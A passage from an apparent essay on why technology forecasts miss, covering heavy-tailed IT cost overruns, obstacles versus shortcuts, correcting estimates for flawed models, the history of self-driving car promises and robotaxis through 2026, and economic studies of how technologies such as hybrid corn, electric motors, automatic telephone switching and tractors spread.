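Flyvbjerg and colleagues claim that the average cost overrun does not exist, because the fitted curve has no finite mean in part of the extreme tail. The average there would never settle on a value, however many projects they collected. This claim seems too strong for IT projects as a whole, because the curve that fits the most overruns does have a finite mean.

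Delays also had a heavy tail, though a less extreme one. The curve fitted to the 962 projects with schedule data implies that about 20% of those that took at least twice as long as planned took at least four times as long. An earlier study of 106 software projects at one company, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, found that projects took, on average, about twice as long as estimated. The worst overran by nearly 700%, and the ratios of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal distribution.

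The IT projects came in under budget about as often as over it. That doesn't fit the hidden-obstacle model, in which obstacles make 98% of plans for the made-up project too early. The estimates usually included an allowance of no more than 15%, so padding alone can't explain the difference. Many of the projects were for familiar purposes such as managing supplies or staff, so they may have met few surprises, or savings in some areas may have offset overruns in others. For projects like these, the typical estimate can be about right even though costs run far over the estimates on average.

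The real record is probably worse than these figures. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share data, and those firms may manage projects better than most. The data also leave out cancelled projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the heavy tail comes from connections between the parts of a system, because a fault in one part can force changes in many others. They simulated projects with 300 parts. About half the parts had no connections, but one was linked to 75 others and another to 25. In each of 5,000 runs, one randomly chosen part overran its cost, and the overrun spread to the parts that depended on it. The total costs had a tail that a power law could describe.

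This is weak evidence that connections are the real cause. The researchers gave the simulation two extremely well-connected parts and allowed a single part to overrun by up to 280 times its cost, so some enormous totals were unsurprising. But the mechanism is plausible, and the hidden-obstacle model leaves it out by treating obstacles as independent. If one obstacle tends to cause others, very long delays will be more common than the model implies.

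### Surprises that save time

Some of the things a forecast leaves out save time, and the assumption that they all add time is the weakest premise in the argument for lateness. In the early twentieth century, Australians were trying to get rid of an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. A planner who counted on workers uprooting it by hand would have expected the job to take a very long time. In the 1920s people released a moth that ate the cactus and wiped it out. Steele and Stefánsson, who use this example, add that some other imported pest controls in Australia went badly. They also think that reflecting sunlight on a large scale to cool the planet could have unforeseen effects that make it a much better or much worse idea than it now looks.

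An unforeseen obstacle delays everyone who has to get past it. An unforeseen route to the same goal can only bring the date forward, because people can stay on the old route if the new one turns out to be slower. Forecasters will tend to give dates that are too early if they overlook obstacles and too late if they overlook routes.

Which error matters more depends partly on how many ways there are to succeed. Suppose a task is equally likely to take 1, 4 or 7 years, an average of 4. If three laboratories try it independently and only one has to succeed, the first success comes after 2 years on average. If a product needs three such tasks and separate teams work on them at the same time, the last one is finished after 6 years on average. The table compares this with less uncertain work.

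| Possible times for each piece | Average wait if one success is enough | Average wait if the product needs all three |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 3, 4 or 5 years | 3.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 1, 4 or 7 years | 2 years | 6 years |

Greater uncertainty makes the first success come earlier and the last one later, even though each piece still takes 4 years on average. A forecaster who looked only at that average would predict the first success too late and the last one too early.

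Research milestones often need only one success. A forecast that AI will solve a certain mathematical problem comes true as soon as any laboratory solves it with AI by any method. This may partly explain why AI's results in mathematics came so much earlier than most forecasters expected. More laboratories help less if they all use the same approach, because one unforeseen obstacle can then stop them all.

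Projects with a fixed specification usually need every part to work. The owners of the industrial plants RAND studied had each chosen one process, so they had to fix any problem with impurities before the plant could run properly. Deploying AI tends to be similar. An insurer needs a program that can handle bad scans, satisfy the regulator and work with its existing software, and even a very good solution to one of those problems doesn't solve the other two.

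The further away a forecast date is, the more a surprise can bring it forward. A surprise can shorten a ten-month plan by ten months at most, but an event expected in fifty years could come decades early. The researchers who in 2016 expected AI to need until 2066 to prove important theorems could have overestimated the wait by forty years.

Shortcuts would have to be quite common to cancel out the obstacles in the ten-month project. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone finds a different, obstacle-free route that takes 5 months. The expected finish then falls from 16.6 months to 14.3, which is still well past the planned date. The chance of a shortcut would have to be 57% to bring the expected finish back to 10 months. A team working to a fixed specification is unlikely to be that lucky, but a field with hundreds of groups working on the same problem might be.

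When planners add up listed tasks and most of the omissions are obstacles, the date will be too early however level-headed the planners are. Someone could object that unknown unknowns should only make a forecaster less certain, in both directions, and that building projects run late because of the planning fallacy. This is a fair point about forecasts that already include a normal amount of trouble, such as one that extends the past improvement of solar panels, because the trend already reflects earlier obstacles and shortcuts.

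### Correcting for a flawed model

A forecaster can also allow for omissions without deciding what they are. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg proposed a way of doing this for estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. When a scientific report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure is really the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The full chance also has to cover the possibility that the argument is flawed:

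P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the scientists made a mistake.

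The same formula works for dates. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a technology will arrive by 2030. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the model omits something essential, and that if it does, the chance of arrival by 2030 is only 30%. The corrected figure is

(0.9 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.72, or 72%.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is flawed by asking whether its background theory and particular model are adequate and whether its calculations are correct. For an AI forecast, the theory might be that progress depends mainly on computing power, and the model might be a curve fitted to past results. A forecaster who is 90% sure of the theory, 80% sure of the model if the theory holds, and 97% sure of the arithmetic should be about 70% sure of the whole argument. Even 97% may be too high, since Ord and colleagues cite audits that found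 errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, though an error may be too small to change the answer.

The correction moves the model's figure towards the one the forecaster would believe if the model were flawed, which is 30% in this example, so it doesn't always push the predicted date later.

| Chance by 2030 according to the model | Corrected chance |
|---|---|
| 90% | 72% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 16% |

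Ord and colleagues make the same point about their own method. An extremely low estimate will almost always rise and an extremely high one will almost always fall, but an estimate in between can move either way.

The figure for a flawed model is also the hardest to justify, because it depends on what the model has left out. Suppose an overlooked obstacle would cut the chance of arrival by 2030 to 8%, and an overlooked shortcut would raise it to 96%. If three quarters of the possible omissions are obstacles, the average chance is 30%, as in the example. If only half are, the average is 52%, and the corrected forecast rises from 72% to 79%.

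## Self-driving cars as a test of the three causes

Self-driving cars make a useful test because companies publicly predicted when the cars would arrive, and California has made the companies report how the cars perform. Most of the predicted dates were too early, but in San Francisco the cars arrived years before one of their best-known critics expected.

### Desert races and dated promises

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest to finish a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle went a little over seven miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In 2007, six finished a course of about 60 miles on the streets of a disused air base, among other moving cars but with no pedestrians or traffic lights.

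Google hired several of the leading racers and began its own project in 2009. Over the next decade it and the carmakers made promises like these:

| Who and when | Promise | Due | Position at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | People could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could experience a self-driving car | 2017 | Members of the public rode in Google's cars near Phoenix, with an employee at the wheel |
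| Nissan, August 2013 | "Commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" | 2020 | Nissan sold only systems that a driver had to supervise |
| Ford, August 2016 | A "fully autonomous" car in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Ford's test cars still had safety drivers |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Tesla had not made the trip |
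| General Motors, November 2017 | A driverless taxi service in big cities | 2019 | GM had postponed the launch |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxis (taxis without a driver) |

Brin's forecast was arguably the most accurate, if cars with an employee at the wheel count. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was the furthest off. He expected a software update to turn cars that Tesla had already sold into taxis. Tesla's robotaxi fleet had a little over 1,300 vehicles in December 2026, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

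Of these promises, the drive to New York needed only a demonstration, Ford's service needed a product, and a million robotaxis would have needed widespread adoption. Musk didn't deliver even the demonstration on time, so slow adoption can't be the whole explanation.

Brooks, the roboticist discussed earlier, keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his strict scoring, none had come true.

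### The first driverless services

In 2015 Google gave a blind man a ride through Austin, Texas, in a car with no steering wheel, test driver or police escort. Google had spent about $1.1 billion on the project by then, and it took another five years to turn the demonstration into a product.

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Two years later it was the first company to get California's permission to test cars with nobody at the wheel (Hawkins, 2018), but it limited the tests to five communities around its headquarters that it already knew well. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and very little rain.

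Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise was not fully open with regulators about the crash. California suspended its driverless permits that month, and GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

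Many other companies have given up with less publicity. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test self-driving cars with a driver on board, down from a peak of 58.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury in 270 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in comparable conditions.

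Waymo began 2026 in five cities and had promised to add five more. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that it was in 15 by November, so it expanded faster than it had forecast. Its forecast for rides looks too optimistic. *Waymo Production Autonomous Driving Deployment*, a set of unofficial notes, gives the company's target as a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

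Waymo has struggled on freeways. It first offered the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025, suspended them in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and brought them back gradually from late July. Then three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, and another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

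Tesla is much smaller than Waymo but growing quickly. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles with no safety monitor on board in their best week up to mid-October, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring. Tesla serves eight cities in Texas and Florida. *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari) reports that it also operates in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with drivers supervising. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco in vehicles with no steering wheel. In mid-2026, its San Francisco service was still not really open to the public.

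In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless cars in several large cities.

Waymo and Tesla disagree about how to get to full self-driving. Tesla started with driver-assistance software and kept improving it. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo calls this route a "false summit". That amounts to accusing Tesla of the first-step fallacy. Tesla's driverless miles in Austin make the accusation less convincing than it would have been in 2024, although they don't show how safe the cars are.

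### Why the last errors take so long

A self-driving car can handle most of an ordinary trip fairly early in its development. The remaining failures come from very many different rare situations, so fixing the failures in one of them reduces the total only slightly.

A hypothetical self-driving car can't handle nine kinds of situation that each come up once every 100 miles, nine more that each come up once every 1,000 miles, another nine that each come up once every 10,000 miles, and so on. It starts out failing about once every 10 miles, and its engineers solve the most common problems first.

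| Problems solved | Share of failures removed | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 |
| 9 | 90% | 100 |
| 18 | 99% | 1,000 |
| 27 | 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 36 | 99.99% | 100,000 |
| 45 | 99.999% | 1,000,000 |

Each tenfold gain in miles between failures takes nine more solutions. If each solution takes two months, the team removes 90% of the failures in the first year and a half and may well think it is nearly finished. Reaching a million miles between failures takes another six years. Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system until 2022, calls this a "march of nines" and thinks each extra nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work.

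Each step could take more or less work in reality. It could take more because engineers also have to find the rare problems, and the rarer a problem is, the harder it is to find. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles, during which a once-in-a-million-miles event would have come up about ten times. Its fleet now drives enough to meet the same event about four times a week. Waymo accepts in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that nobody can find every rare case on the road, so it also creates them in simulation. The steps could take less work because a better general model may solve many problems at once, while the made-up team solves them one at a time. Waymo has replaced many specialised programs with a few large models partly for that reason, though one of its vice presidents told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*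 (2026) that better AI alone isn't enough.

How reliable real cars look depends heavily on which failures we count.

| Cars | Event | Miles between events |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Remote staff help the car | About 5 |
| Waymo in California, July to September 2026 | Remote staff help a stopped car | About 200 |
| Waymo tests in California, 2024 | Safety driver takes over | About 10,000 |
| Zoox tests in California, 2024 | Safety driver takes over | About 28,000 |
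| Waymo in California, July to September 2026 | Any collision, however minor | About 170,000 |

The 2026 figures come from *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), an analysis of state data. The other three appear in calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News.

The test figures don't show that Zoox has the better car, because takeovers depend on where a company tests and how cautious its drivers are. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Companies don't have to report takeovers for services they have fully deployed. The DMV plans to replace takeovers with other measures, such as hard braking and cars that get stuck.

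A request for help doesn't always mean that a car has failed. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but the company had programmed them to check with a person in some cases. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened much of San Francisco. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many sent requests at once that the remote staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections. The hidden-obstacle model treats delays as independent, but this failure happened because the requests had a common cause.

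### Brooks's predictions for cars and robots

Brooks published much later dates in January 2018, before most of the executives' promises had come due. He has promised to review his dates every year until 2050. His latest review, from the summer of 2026, is *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | The largest operator is in 15 cities |
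| Driverless taxis that stop wherever the passenger wants, in part of one major city | 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this, with remote help |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Demonstration 2025, deployment 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
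| Skilful robot hands generally available | 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | 2048 | Open |

Brooks has already marked the 50-city prediction as correct, more than a year early. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities at the end of 2026 and didn't believe it could grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo is growing faster than he assumed, but it would still have to more than triple its number of cities in a year to reach 50.

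He has also marked his predictions about elderly-care and parcel robots as correct, because he sees no real progress after more than eight years. He now thinks he was too optimistic about both. In 2018 he expected governments to pay for basic research on care robots as populations aged, and they haven't. Even the small robots that deliver food need at least three people for each delivery: one to load the food, one to take it out, and a remote operator in case of trouble.

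He may have been too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla's taxis without a steering wheel were "years away from any realistic deployment". That September, the company began carrying passengers in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

### Whether remote help counts

The 2032 prediction is the hardest to score. Brooks conceded in January 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he had predicted, eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count it as an error because, in his view, the cars still depend on people out of sight, while companies had promised cars that would drive themselves.

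He describes three groups of them. Customer service agents take calls from passengers. Remote staff look at images from a car and give it instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers use an app called Honk to find jobs fixing small problems on site, such as a door that a passenger left open, for around $20 each.

A commenter in the Hacker News discussion accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and argued that a car that drives 10,000 miles between takeovers is self-driving. Another replied that the companies were doing the lawyering, since remote help doesn't count as a takeover. The first commenter accepted the correction and proposed a new test, under which Waymo's cars would not qualify as self-driving if they needed a person every 10 to 20 minutes.

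Nobody in that discussion had a figure for Waymo. Brooks wrote in January that people believed robotaxis needed help every few miles. In the California data that Hubbard analysed, they needed it about once every 200 miles, or once every ten hours at an average of 20 miles an hour, so Waymo easily passes the critic's test. However, the count covers stops and may miss instructions that staff gave to a moving car.

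Brooks also says that a car that relies on remote help does not qualify as "level 4", the industry's term for a car that needs no human driver within a set area and conditions. But since 2021, the standard that defines the levels has explicitly allowed remote staff to give a driverless car information or advice. The change came three years after he made his predictions, which lends some support to his complaint that the meaning of "self-driving" has drifted.

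Brooks's complaint about the companies is therefore stronger than his defence of his own date. Passengers in 2017 would reasonably have expected a car that never needed a person. But his 2018 prediction was for a driverless taxi that picks people up and drops them off anywhere within a limited area, with no condition about remote staff. On an ordinary reading, Waymo met most of that prediction about eight years early. Its service falls short mainly because the car still chooses some of the stopping places, and Brooks reports that it rarely drops him right at his house.

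He doesn't always choose criteria that favour him. For the 50-city prediction, he agreed to count services with remote help, which made the prediction more likely to fail.

The same commenter raised a similar objection about Brooks's forecast that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot for cluttered homes before 2026. Brooks has since ruled out small four-legged robots that scramble over the clutter, because they aren't safe around children and can't do anything useful. His original prediction included neither condition. But he did write "navigate around", and another commenter pointed out that these robots charge through the clutter without recognising it.

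Driverless taxis are supposed to be cheaper, and remote help probably costs little compared with a driver's wages. Waymo's staff help about four times per 100 rides. If each case took three minutes, that would be about seven seconds of paid time per ride. Cleaning, charging, towing and closing doors probably cost more than remote help. Empty driving probably does too, since almost half of the miles that Waymo's cars drove in California last summer were without a passenger.

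### Dividing the delay

Misjudged difficulty probably explains most of the wait up to 2020. Regulation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because Waymo had its California permit two years before it opened a driverless service to the public anywhere, and it opened that service in Arizona, which had few rules. Customers can't have caused the delay either, because they had no service to use. Ford lost patience with the technology itself and stopped funding its self-driving partner in 2022. Its chief executive said at the time that profitable self-driving cars at scale were "a long way off".

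It is much harder to say how much of that wait came from obstacles that nobody had listed, because the companies have not published their original schedules. Rare situations also blur the distinction between misjudged difficulty and omission. Any engineer in 2012 knew that strange things happen on roads, so the category was on the list, like "all other problems" on the fault tree for a car that won't start, but nobody could have named everything in it. Construction zones were foreseeable, so Waymo's trouble with them is misjudged difficulty. A pedestrian trapped under the car after another driver hit her, or a whole city's traffic lights going dark together, looks more like an omission. Cruise's lack of candour with its regulator, which no engineering plan would include, also contributed to the company's collapse.

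Since 2020, slow rollout has mattered more. Americans drive roughly 63 billion miles a week, and in the spring of 2026 Waymo's cars drove about one in every 16,000 of those miles. Building the fleet and testing in each new city take time, and getting permission can take years. According to a letter from California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC 2026), the state set rules for free driverless rides in 2018 and for paid ones in 2020, and it approved Waymo's latest expansion only in August 2026. Tesla has concentrated on Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions.

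But slow rollout is still hard to separate from unfinished engineering. The cars that worked in a dry suburb in 2020 were not ready for central San Francisco, and nobody has yet shown that Waymo's service can cope with a snowy winter. If an obstacle counts as slow adoption only when it delays an already reliable product, then California's freeway ban counts as an engineering delay, even though a regulator imposed it, because the cars kept driving into construction zones after Waymo had tried to fix the problem.

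## Why new technologies spread slowly through an industry

Robotaxis still provide too small a share of travel for anyone to tell how they will spread, but records of several older technologies run from the first users to nearly the last. Economists have used these records to work out why firms and farmers can take decades to adopt something that already works.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred strains, yields about 15 to 20% more than the corn American farmers used to grow. G.H. Shull suggested the idea in 1908, but the seed was too expensive to sell widely until Donald Jones found a better way of crossing the strains in 1918. In March 1925 Henry A. Wallace wrote in a farming magazine that he was certain the revolution would come "within 10 or 15 years". The share of Iowa's corn land planted with hybrids rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Wallace got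 the date right even though he had a stake in the technology and founded a hybrid seed company in 1926.

The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how the seed spread in 31 states. It usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as farmers ran out of suitable land to switch. On a graph, the share of land planted with hybrids forms an S. Griliches summarised each state's record with a logistic curve:

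*P* = *K* / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bt*))

- *P* is the percentage of corn land planted with hybrids at time *t*, in years.
- *K* is the ceiling, the percentage at which hybrids level off.
- *b* is the growth rate.
- *a* moves the whole curve earlier or later.

The technology spreads at a rate of *bP*(1 − *P*/*K*), which is low at the start because *P* is small and low again at the end because *P* is close to its ceiling, *K*.

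We can use the formula to calculate how long *P* takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. At 10%, *a* + *bt* equals −2.197, which is minus the natural logarithm of 9. At 90%, it equals +2.197. The time between the two is therefore 4.39 divided by the growth rate *b*, or about 11 years when *b* is 0.4.

| State | Reached 10% of its ceiling | Growth rate | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
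|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| West Virginia | 1940 | 0.39 | 11.3 | 85% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% |

Forecasters can easily misread the start of such a curve. Suppose that 1% of insurers use a claims program and that the number of users is growing by almost half each year, a continuous growth rate of 0.4 per year. If that growth continued unchanged, every insurer would have the program in 11.5 years. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, only half would have it by then. A more cautious forecaster might assume that the same number of insurers will join every year as in the first, and would predict less than 7%.

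Alabama's farmers started growing hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa's, mostly because they had no good hybrids to buy. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for different climates, and they produced few for the South until the mid-1940s. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) explains that seed companies went first to the places where they expected the most profit. In the Corn Belt, salesmen called on each farmer, but southern farms grew too little corn to make those visits worthwhile.

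Once good hybrid corn seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. A 15% improvement adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 on land that yields 20. Even in Iowa, hardly any farmers planted only hybrids the first time. They tried a small area, saw how it did, and planted more the next year.

Griliches also tried to explain the differences between states using measures of living standards, but without success. He admits that it is hard to separate the effects of poor land and poor farmers, since the two usually went together. But in the dry west of Kansas and Nebraska, farmers were not especially poor and still switched slowly, which supports his view that profit mattered most.

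### Which firms adopt first

Mansfield's *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) fitted similar curves to twelve innovations in brewing, coal mining, steel and railroads. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to start using an important innovation, according to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*.

In Mansfield's model, a firm is more likely to adopt a technique if many others already use it and if it is very profitable, and less likely if it requires a large investment. Differences in profit and cost explained almost all the variation in how fast innovations spread within an industry. But his equation had six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only twelve innovations, so the close fit is limited evidence for the model.

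*Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (Mansfield, 1965) also looked at which firms were first to adopt each of fourteen innovations. Larger firms and those with more to gain tended to adopt sooner. A firm's growth, profits, ready cash and the age of its managers made no consistent difference. Firms that were early with one innovation were often late with another, so a forecaster can't identify a fixed group of pioneers and assume the rest will follow.

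A firm that has started to use a technology may take years to finish. It took about fifteen years for all the major railroads to begin using diesel locomotives. Mansfield measured how long each of thirty railroads then took to go from 10% diesels to 90%. The average was nine years, but six railroads took only three or four, and three took at least fourteen. A survey that counted railroads with at least one diesel would have greatly overstated how far the change from steam had gone.

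### Factories built around a steam engine

The first public power stations opened in 1881, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. They took about two more decades to reach half, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of work by the economic historian Paul David. If adoption followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that pace would mean a growth rate of about 0.14 per year, and going from 10% to 90% would take about 31 years.

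In *Computer and Dynamo*, David used electrification to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one huge engine. According to History News Network's account of his argument, the building had several floors stacked around the engine, and the belts that carried its power all ran at the same speed.

*Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how manufacturers replaced this system in three stages. First they replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same long shafts. Then they divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. Finally they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

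Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places the whole shift from shafts to electric motors between 1880 and 1930. Factories saved some energy, but they gained much more by producing more with the same labour and equipment. Most of that gain came from reorganising the factory. A machine with its own motor no longer had to stand beside a shaft, so manufacturers could arrange machines to suit the work.

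A factory owner who only replaced the steam engine with a big motor would have seen little benefit and had little reason to hurry. The large gains required a different layout, and sometimes a different building. A forecaster in 1881 who knew exactly how good motors would become could still have been decades too early in predicting their effect on factories.

### AT&T's telephone operators

AT&T took nearly a century to automate one job, connecting telephone calls. It was the largest US company for most of the twentieth century, with plenty of money and even more control over its operations than factory owners had over their buildings and machines. Its operators connected calls by hand and once made up more than half of its workforce. Inventors built machines for this work in the 1880s, but AT&T began installing them on a large scale only in the late 1910s.

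Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, argue that the delay was long because nearly every other activity at AT&T interacted with the operators' work of switching calls. The company could not simply replace an operator with a machine. It first had to adapt the machines and the business to each other. Callers also needed telephones with dials, and had to dial numbers themselves instead of asking an operator to connect them.

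Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Answering the Call of Automation* that AT&T mechanised more than half of its network between 1920 and 1940. The rest took decades more because automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. AT&T extended it as the equipment improved and the markets grew. The Depression and the Second World War also slowed the work, but they came too late to explain the delay in the first thirty years.

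Connecting a call is a narrow task, and a forecaster who looked only at that task would have expected machines to take it over quickly. AT&T's history is good evidence that even a big, rich and well-informed firm may not automate a task as soon as it has a machine that can do it. We can't tell from one company's history how often other firms run into the same trouble.

### Tractors and horses

American farmers took more than fifty years to replace horses and mules with tractors. Economists often read such a long delay as a sign that something, such as a lack of credit or information, was stopping people from making a profitable change.

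Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, tested whether any such obstacle was needed to explain farmers' behaviour. They built a model in which farmers face no frictions and always choose the more profitable option, and compared it with the record from 1910 to 1960. Tractors spread about as slowly in the model as they did in reality. Tractors kept improving throughout the period, so a farmer who waited got a better one. Horses needed more labour than tractors, but this made them relatively unprofitable only once farm wages rose.

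The fit shows that fifty years of delay is not enough evidence to call farmers backward. It doesn't prove that they had all the credit and information they needed, because a model that included shortages of either might also have fitted the record.

Early tractors could also do much less than later ones. Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that tractors spread quickly in the few kinds of farm work they were suited to, and more widely only after manufacturers had made them more versatile. Early tractors couldn't handle some farmers' crops, so the year in which the tractor became a reliable product differs from farmer to farmer.

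Metcalfe sees this as a general problem with fitting a single S-curve. The curve assumes a fixed ceiling and growth rate, but manufacturers improve a technology and change its price while it spreads. Makers of the older technology may improve their product too, as builders of sailing ships did when they faced competition from steam.

### Adoption lags across countries

These cases are all American. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that, on average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a newer study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies, including more recent digital and energy ones, in 139 countries and puts the average at 41 years.

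The 45-year figure is an average across rich and poor countries, so it would be a bad estimate of how long a US industry will take. It also measures something different from the 11 years in the logistic example, which start once a tenth of the eventual users have switched.

Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use also converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

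Some of the apparent speed-up could arise because recent inventions haven't existed long enough for the longest waits to appear in the records. No country can yet have waited fifty years for a technology invented in 1990, for example. This probably doesn't account for the whole change, but it is a reason not to extend the trend too confidently.

Countries still use new technologies unequally, even though the technologies arrive faster. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries had become more alike, while the gap in how widely they eventually used a technology had grown. In the World Intellectual Property Organization study, developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report that diffusion does not follow a logistic curve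 when they measure how heavily people use a technology as well as how many have it.

### The productivity J-curve

Electric motors, telephone switches and computers all needed complementary investment, meaning the retraining, redesign, data and equipment a firm needs before it can profit from a new technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this spending can make a useful technology look like a failure at first.

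Suppose an insurer has 100 staff who each process 10 claims a week, for a total of 1,000. It buys claims-processing software and takes 20 staff off claims for a year to redesign forms and train colleagues. The other 80 still process 10 claims each, so the weekly total falls to 800, or 8 per employee. Measured productivity has dropped by 20%, although nobody is working less well and the 20 are building something valuable. Once they return, the 100 staff process 1,300 claims a week. Productivity appears to rise by more than 60% from its low point, but some of that rise is the return on a year's work that nobody counted as an investment.

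On a graph, productivity traces a rough J, dipping and then climbing above its starting point. Errors in national statistics can follow the same pattern, because the statistics record wages and equipment much better than new ways of working. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted the US figures for uncounted investment in computer hardware and software. Their estimate of total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used, was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017.

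Statistics can dip even when firms aren't losing anything. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for real losses in US factories, using Census Bureau surveys that covered 2017 and 2021. About 23% of plants used AI in 2021, mostly before language models were widely available. They used it for jobs such as checking quality, scheduling production and maintaining equipment.

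McElheran and colleagues found that plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use went with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after allowing for many other differences between plants. The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing plants that a shortage of AI skills had held back with plants that it hadn't. This gave a loss of about 44%, but that estimate applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on those skills, and the researchers don't consider it typical. Staff skills could also affect productivity in other ways, so the 1.33% seems a safer guide to the ordinary plant, though it may not be purely an effect of AI.

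The losses were more than an accounting problem. Plants that used AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff, which suggests that they were reorganising production. Older plants lost the most productivity, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well before.

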